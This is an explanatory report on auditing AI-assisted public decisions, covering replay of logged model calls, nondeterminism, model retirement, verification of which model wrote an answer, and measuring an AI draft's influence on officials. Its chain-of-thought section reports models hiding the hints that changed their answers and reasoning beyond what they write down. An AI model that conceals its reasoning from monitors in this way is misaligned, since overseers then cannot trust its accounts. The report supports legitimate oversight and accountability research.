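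Replaying an agent with the logged tool results is safer than connecting it to live tools, which might enter a second refusal in Ms Hall's file. But if the agent takes a step it didn't take the first time, the log won't contain a result for that step.

### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model often produces different text from the same input, even with the temperature at 0. The model gives every possible next token a score, and at that setting the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the text should be the same every time.

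One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A shared server processes several people's requests together in a *batch*. It divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes, which can change their order. The caseworker's draft at 10:42 therefore depended very slightly on how many other people were using the service, which the office's log doesn't record.

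Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) measured the effect. The company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

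Both answers are right, since Queens is part of New York City. An investigator should therefore compare the substance of the answers and decide beforehand what counts as the same result. For Ms Hall, the same result might be a refusal based on an income of £1,740.

The researchers then rewrote the model's arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slowed the server. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with the first version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

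Later work has reduced the slowdown without removing it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) added the fix to SGLang, a program for running models, with a slowdown of about 34% according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown also affects other users. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that if one of 11 simultaneous requests needed an exactly repeatable answer, the server's total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their own system checks and corrects only the requests that need repeatable answers, and they list auditing among the uses that need them.

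The fix doesn't always work either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. With the small model Gemma3-4B, all four configurations sometimes gave different token scores for the same text. Their own software passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

A model's output can vary even without batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a model on a single request at a time and still got different texts until they switched off one component of the chipmaker's software. In one run, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the text. Their method made the text repeat exactly, but only on the same hardware, with the same software versions and numerical precision. An archive in 2036 would have to keep 2026 machines running or accept small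 differences.

Exact repetition can also mislead. Suppose the model would refuse Ms Hall in a third of runs on an ordinary server. On a server set up to give the same output every time, it might approve her 100 times out of 100, which would make the logged refusal look like a forgery. To find out what the model tended to do, the investigator should run it the way the office's supplier did.

### Hosted models change and disappear

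Most offices use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, so they can't keep a copy. They depend on the provider to keep the same model available under the same name.

A model's name does not always identify a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that points to the latest dated version of that model, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version. Even when the weights are fixed, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, and Anthropic says this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

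Google switches its "latest" aliases to each new release. In October 2026 it also began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An investigator who typed the old name from a log could get an answer from the wrong model, so investigators should record which model answered in every replay. Google Cloud typically returns an error message for retired models, which is less likely to mislead anyone.

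Many models don't last as long as the period in which people can challenge a decision:

| Model | Date of release or version | End of ordinary access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 |

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models, unless safety or compliance requires less, though it announced the shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity.

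Providers also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated its own in July. OpenAI used to offer a "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, but said that answers to matching requests would only "mostly be identical". Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when the seed and the provider's system configuration match.

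Anthropic has made the clearest promise about preservation. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That makes a later replay possible, but gives Ms Hall's lawyer no right to one. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still offers it to paying users of its app, and to developers by request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit to keeping other models available in the same way, because the cost rises with each model Anthropic keeps running.

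### Models an archive can hold

An *open-weight* model avoids this dependence because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The model in the Feynman test has 235 billion weights and takes up 470 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing it would cost about $140 a year at $25 per terabyte per month.

Running the model is harder, because the weights alone would fill almost six graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the archive would also need software that still works with them. The archive must also have the exact version the supplier used, because suppliers often run compressed versions of open models, which are cheaper but can answer differently. The office therefore has to record that version and check that the licence lets the archive keep it.

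### Reporting a replay as a frequency

Because answers vary, an investigator should run each input many times and report how often each result appears. Suppose 92 of 100 replays refuse Ms Hall on an income of £1,740. The Wilson interval, a standard allowance for chance in a limited number of runs, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.92), n is the number of runs (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.904 ± 0.054. The investigator could report that the model repeats the logged refusal in an estimated 92% of runs, with a 95% interval of 85% to 96%, and add the date, model version and settings.

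The interval doesn't account for differences between the replay and the original call, such as a new safety filter. The 92% describes the model's tendency, but the model ran only once on 14 April 2026 and might have given the less common answer. Only a record made at the time can show whether it did. If the log is missing, the 92% also isn't the probability that the model supplied the figure in the letter, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake by hand.

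A log can be accurate even if replays rarely or never produce the answer it records. If none of 100 replays repeats the logged answer, the true rate is probably below 3%. But an office that makes 10,000 such calls would get an answer with a 1% rate about 100 times. If that answer is a wrongful refusal, people will complain about it, so investigators will see far more of the model's rare mistakes than they would in a random sample.

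Replay is more informative when it compares two versions of an input. If repeating the rule on one-off payments cuts refusals from 92 in 100 to 15 in 100, the difference is 77 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 68 to 86. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the office should change the prompt and recheck its old refusals.

Testing for discrimination takes more work. A hundred runs of one application show how the model treats that application, not how it treats applicants over 40. To reach a conclusion about the group, an investigator needs many different applications, each in two versions that differ only in age. Small effects also need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 50% to 55%, an investigator comparing two separate groups would need about 1,600 applications in each. (Comparing two versions of the same application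 usually takes fewer.)

### Checking which model wrote a logged answer

A log can record the wrong model because of a mistake, a supplier's substitution or a forgery. Generating the text again is a poor way to check which model was used, because one changed token can alter all the text after it. Gond and colleagues found that two runs of the same request often matched for hundreds of tokens, then had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

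A better test gives the model the logged text one token at a time and checks whether it would have generated each next token. A near-tie between tokens then counts as one mismatch instead of spoiling the comparison for everything after it. Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed a version of this test in 2025. Within 300 tokens, a little more than the length of the housing letter, their version distinguished a model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly. The test requires the weights, the exact input and the seed, which customers of a hosted model may not have.

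Another method, TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, has the server save a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations when it generates the text. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 2.3 kilobytes for the housing letter. In their tests, the fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker still needs the model's weights, and the supplier has to save the fingerprints from the start.

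An outsider who can only send prompts to a service can compare its answers with a trusted sample. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tried this in 2024. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. If someone saved a sample in 2026, the method can later show whether a service still runs the same model, but it can't identify the source of an individual letter.

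A careful forger with access to the model could still get past all of these methods by running the model until it produced a convenient answer and putting that answer in the log. Detecting this requires either a hash deposited with an outsider at the time of the original call or the provider's own record of that call.

### Which models are worth keeping

Preserving a model makes most sense when its output affects many people and nobody can check it by other means. Reviewing Ms Hall's refusal doesn't require the model, because anyone can redo the sum in her letter, but a score of 61 out of 100 can't be checked that way. Large employers, and agencies that use such scores to select people for benefit fraud checks, visa refusals or police attention, have the strongest case for keeping the model until the last deadline for a challenge. They should prefer open-weight models where they are good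 enough. A national archive could then hold a single copy for all the agencies that used the same model.

An agency that needs a hosted model could require the provider, by contract, to keep the weights and run replays for an auditor or a court. A small office may lack the bargaining power to get such a term, and for routine letters it wouldn't be worth paying for.

An office that can't preserve the model can test it before the provider withdraws it. With 60 days' notice, for example, the office could draw 500 past decisions and run each one 20 times as logged and 20 times with one detail changed, such as the claimant's age. That makes 20,000 calls, or about five hours of ordinary traffic for the organisation with 10,000 staff. The office should file the results with the test inputs, the system prompt, the settings and the exact model ID. An investigator in 2029 could then see how often the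 model made a particular mistake, but only if the office had tested for it in 2026.

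## Inferring whether the AI changed the decision

Replay can show that the model usually drafts a refusal in Ms Hall's case, but not what the caseworker would have decided without the draft. The claim that the draft influenced the decision is a *counterfactual*, meaning a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

No log can contain the decision that the caseworker would have reached alone, because nobody made it. Investigators of police misconduct may soon face the same problem. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. If investigators found a prompt asking whether to drop a case, and the officer then did what Copilot advised, they would still have to work out what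 the officer would have done alone.

An investigator also has to specify what would have replaced the output. If the benefits office had never bought the tool, the caseworker would have added up the payslips by hand and might have made the same mistake about the bonus. If the tool had worked properly, the draft would have given the average as £1,450, and the caseworker would probably have approved the claim. So the model's error may have lost Ms Hall the supplement even if buying the tool made no difference.

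The counterfactual test also fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If a colleague's note in the file had also put the average at £1,740, removing either the draft or the note alone would not have changed the decision. The test would therefore count neither as a cause, even though the caseworker relied on both. The humanities cases raise this problem because the officials who used ChatGPT's answers were also looking for other grounds to cancel the grants.

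### Recording a judgement before the AI's

The most direct evidence of influence is the official's own judgement, recorded before they see the AI's output. If the caseworker had entered "approve, £1,450" at 10:40 and then sent a refusal at 10:51, the draft would be the most likely cause of the change. If they had entered "refuse, £1,740", they would have made the mistake before seeing the draft, although a correct draft might have led them to fix it.

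For decisions about amounts, researchers calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an officer values a claimant's flood damage at £1,000, an AI tool suggests £1,600, and the officer pays £1,450. The weight of advice is (1,450 − 1,000) / (1,600 − 1,000) = 450 / 600, or 0.75, so the officer moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's figure. The weight would be 0 if the officer had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it. In a 2019 experiment by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. They gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people.

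The formula is unreliable when the officer's first figure is close to the AI's. An officer who begins at £1,590, sees £1,600 and pays £1,620 gets a weight of 3, which is meaningless, and if the first two figures are equal the formula divides by zero. People also change their minds when they reconsider a case without advice. An office can allow for this by asking some officers to reconsider without seeing the AI's figure. If they typically raise their valuations by £50, only about £400 of a typical £450 increase is due to the advice, and the weight falls to 0.67.

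For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent is the *switch rate*, the share of disagreements in which the official switches to the AI's answer. If the official and the AI initially disagree in 20 of 100 cases and the official switches in 15, the switch rate is 75%. But the AI has changed at most 15% of all decisions, because the two agreed from the start in 80 cases and the official did not switch in the other 5.

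A high switch rate isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the AI was right in 12 of the 20 disagreements, and the official switched in 11 of those 12 but in only 4 of the 8 where the AI was wrong. The official was telling good advice from bad, but five people still got a wrong decision. Four of those decisions were wrong because the official switched, and one because the official didn't.

If assessing a claim by hand takes four minutes, a caseworker with forty cases a day would spend 160 minutes on first judgements, and the office would lose much of the tool's benefit. Asking for first judgements in a random 5% of cases would take eight minutes a day. That is enough to estimate a switch rate over a few months, but it leaves 95% of claimants without a first judgement on file. An office could reasonably require one for every decision where a mistake could do serious harm, such as whether to take a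 child into care.

Busy staff may also type any answer to unlock the draft. An office can check for this by measuring how accurate the first answers are. If caseworkers decided 90% of cases correctly before the tool arrived and only 60% of their first answers are now correct, many of them aren't trying. Punishing people for switching from their first answer would make this worse, because the safest first answer would then be whatever they expected the AI to say.

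Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice can change how people use it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs meant to make users think, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's. Together these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An office that measures the AI's influence by asking people to answer first may therefore find less influence than there is in ordinary work. Answering first doesn't seem to harm accuracy much. In a 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with 85% accuracy when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the AI, their accuracy was 75%.

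An office can estimate the AI's effect without recording first judgements by withholding the draft in randomly chosen cases. Suppose caseworkers refuse 300 of 1,000 claims with a draft and 240 of 1,000 without one. The tool then adds about 6 percentage points to the refusal rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. That is about 60 extra refusals per 1,000 claims, but the comparison can't identify which claims were refused because of the tool.

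### Experiments on reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues looked for it among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses for six cases and were free to ignore them, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The doctors who were shown some wrong advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who saw only correct advice.

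The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. The housing caseworker could approve the draft with one click, but correcting it meant going back to the payslips.

Some experiments with officials have found little or no effect. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The civil servants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The experiment compared two advisers rather than advice with no advice, so the prediction may still have influenced them. It also took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused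 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge received a score for the risk that an arrested person would miss court or reoffend. It covered about 1,900 arrests. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the scores made little overall difference to the judge's decisions, and a 2025 analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that they didn't make bail decisions more accurate. But the average effect could be small even if the scores made the judge much harsher toward some people and much more lenient toward others.

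*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of a trial can also affect its result by changing how judges respond, since they do not have a fixed tendency to follow algorithms. For example, a judge who sees a score in half of all cases might think harder about it than one who has seen a score in every case for years.

Training seems to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets had a more accurate view of what AI could do and were less prone to automation bias. The study adds that correcting automation bias does not automatically correct the opposite fault, *algorithm aversion*, or discounting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Ignoring the algorithm does not always make decisions fairer, either. *Does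 Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research on pretrial detention in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities.

Drafts can influence people in a way that scores don't, because the writer reads an argument while still forming a view. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI assistant that suggested text for one side argued for that side more often, and a survey afterwards showed that their own opinions had shifted towards it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in two later experiments with 2,582 people. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them made no difference. Participants were ordinary people writing short pieces on public issues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a caseworker applying a rule.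 The effect is more worrying for officials who draft policy papers or references, where there is no calculation to check.

### Clues in ordinary records

Most offices have never run a trial or collected first judgements, so an investigator has to use whatever the work left behind.

An override is good evidence that the AI did not determine that decision, but acceptance is much weaker evidence that it did. McMahon notes that chairs of the National Endowment for the Humanities used to accept the recommendations of their human advisory council more than 90% of the time, because they trusted the peer review behind them. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether officials had that kind of trust or reviewed the recommendations carelessly.

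Written notes can show whether a decision drew on something the algorithm didn't know. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examined a programme in which an algorithm flagged college students at risk and advisers decided what to do. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, about two-thirds of the interventions at Georgia State University were plausibly based on such information. An adviser who writes "mother in hospital, will retake the exam in May" has clearly added information to the decision.

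Timestamps can cast doubt on the claim that a caseworker had already decided before asking the AI for a draft. If the caseworker opened Ms Hall's file 20 seconds before asking, they can't have added up three payslips first, so it is hard to believe they had already decided to refuse. If they opened it 20 minutes before, they could have decided by then. The time between the draft and the approval can't settle this, because the caseworker could have done the thinking before asking for the draft.

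Offices without the tool provide another comparison. Suppose refusals rise from 20% to 27% in an office that adopts it and from 21% to 23% in one that doesn't. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 5 percentage points. This assumes that refusals would otherwise have risen equally in both offices, which would be wrong if a new manager arrived at one of them. The estimate would be too low if staff in the second office were using chatbots on their phones.

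### The order of events in the West Midlands

A cause has to come before its effect, so dates can sometimes rule out influence. They seemed to do so for the invented West Ham match, which reached Birmingham's safety advisory group in writing only after the group had advised a ban. Cooke's letter gave no date for the Copilot search. The next day, Guildford (2026) supplied one in a letter to MPs, and a fuller order of events emerged in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026):

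| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the false match to the silver commander, who puts it in the operational plan |
| 17 September | The manager includes the match in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 1 October | The force talks to Dutch police about the disorder in Amsterdam |
| 8 October | The gold commander asks the advisory group to review whether away fans should attend |
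| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer reason for the force's preference for no away fans |
| 10 October | The gold commander replies with claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group advises the ban |
| 23 October | The false match appears in the force's written report, for the meeting the next day |

The false match therefore reached the commanders almost six weeks before the ban, and an investigator relying on the date of the written report would have wrongly ruled it out as a possible influence. But it probably didn't change their minds. Cooke found that the force's early plans reflected a genuine wish to accommodate Maccabi's fans, and that the force changed its position after the Dutch call and a review of official Dutch reports, when the false match had already been in the plan for more than three weeks.

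The claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss. The Home Affairs Committee calls the force's assessment of events there the "tipping point" and says confidential evidence indicates that some of the assessment's key claims came from a Copilot query. The committee gives no date for the query, and a timestamp would show whether it came before the force settled on a ban. If it did, Copilot may have helped to cause the recommendation. If someone instead ran the query on 9 or 10 October to answer the chair, Copilot only supplied arguments for a conclusion the force had already reached. Even then, the arguments might have helped to persuade the advisory group, although the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October.

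### Why stated reasons are not proof

An official's explanation of a decision is evidence, but people partly reconstruct their decisions when they explain them. In a video for officers policing the match, the silver commander said the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans", but Cooke points out that the recording of the 16 October meeting shows a range of reasons. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the commander's written report, which he wrote after the decision. Cooke put the imbalance down to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

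Honest people can also be unaware of what influenced their decisions. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. A caseworker who says "I'd have refused anyway" may likewise be sincere but wrong. A reason the caseworker wrote down before opening the AI's draft would be much better evidence.

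Some models reason in text before answering. This text, known as a *chain of thought*, does not establish whether the AI changed the decision either. At best it would explain why the model wrote £1,740, not why the caseworker refused the claim.

A model's chain of thought may not explain even how the model reached its figure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a person can follow the text, whether it covers all the reasoning the answer needed, and whether it reflects how the model reasoned. The paper measures the first two properties and leaves the third, *faithfulness*, to other tests. A chain of thought that neatly added up the payslips could pass on the first two even if the model reached its figure another way.

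In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, which showed that the hint had made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In the rest, an investigator reading the reasoning would have missed the cause of the answer.

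Newer models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that as models improve, they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some kinds of training also make models better at controlling what they write in the chain of thought. The office may not have the original text of the reasoning either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers only summaries, and some of Anthropic's models leave the reasoning out by default.

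### Responsibility without proof of influence

Ms Hall doesn't have to prove any of this to overturn the refusal. The office made the decision, and that decision is wrong whether the caseworker or the model miscounted the bonus.

In the humanities grants ruling, McMahon similarly treated ChatGPT's classifications as, in effect, the government's own. McMahon did not ask whether each "Yes" had led to a project losing its funding, or assign any of the blame to the software. One of the ruling's three grounds, alongside free speech and equal protection, was that DOGE officials "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to cancel, though they had no legal power to do so. Congress gave the power to award grants to the agency's chair, who normally has to wait for the advisory council's recommendation. DOGE officials would have lacked that authority even if they had chosen which grants to cancel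 without ChatGPT.

A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Whether the AI's draft influenced the decision still matters for deciding what to do next. If the caseworker's habits caused the refusal, the office should retrain the caseworker. If the draft caused it, the office should fix the tool and look for other victims. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies instead with the people who wrote the procedures. A caseworker with a target of forty cases a day and an instruction to use the tool could fairly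 make that argument.

### A new kind of administrative record

When an American court reviews a federal agency's decision, it normally relies on the *administrative record*, the documents the agency considered. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes extending that record to AI in three ways:

- A **Model and System Dossier** would document the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system that an agency used in an action.
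- A **material-model-change trigger** would define when an update to a system amounts to changing the rule it applies, so that the agency has to go through a legal process first.
- Under **deference to audit**, courts would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise.

Caputo aims to make government easier to understand without making it less capable. One evaluation can support thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight should grow more slowly than the number of decisions. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". If a dossier took 100 hours, documenting every use would take about 226 full-time staff a year, and documenting only the high-impact ones would take 28, either of which the federal government could afford.

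In a case like Ms Hall's, her lawyer could learn from the dossier which version of the system the office was using and whether anyone had tested it on payslips with bonuses. The dossier wouldn't contain the prompt or draft from her case, because it only describes the system, so the lawyer would also need the log.

The humanities grants are a harder test. A dossier on Fox's use of ChatGPT would have had almost nothing under "evaluation", which a judge could have seen within minutes. But the government's first version of the record didn't mention ChatGPT at all, and officials who leave a tool out of the record won't write a dossier on it. The same problem arises in the police case, where the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not initially know about it. The dossier suits systems that an agency has formally adopted. For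 other uses of AI, it would help only if courts treated the lack of a dossier as a fault in itself.

The trigger should count the individual results that change between model versions, after allowing for differences that appear when the same version runs twice. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 old claims through the old and new versions of a model, and each version refuses 300. If 40 claimants went from approval to refusal and 40 from refusal to approval, the update changed the result for 80 people even though the refusal rate stayed the same.

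The process that the trigger starts also matters. Caputo complains that a recent revision of one air-quality limit took three years and 700,000 public comments. Some hosted models stay available for only a few months, so a process that long would outlast them. Publishing a notice with the test results and allowing a short period for objections would be more realistic.

Deferring to an audit would work well for challenges to a whole programme but badly for challenges to individual decisions. A tool that is right 99% of the time would pass most audits and still get 100 of 10,000 claims wrong. A court shouldn't defer to the audit when a claimant can show from three payslips that her claim is one of those 100.

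An audit of the model alone would also miss how people use it. Two tools with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm if staff catch most of one tool's mistakes and few of the other's. *Discretion in the Loop* recommends that studies keep the algorithm's outputs with descriptions of how advisers used them, and agencies could do the same in the dossier. The most useful figure would be the switch rate in cases where the tool was wrong. If caseworkers who begin with the right answer give it up in half of those cases, a court would have good reason to doubt an official who says the draft made no difference.
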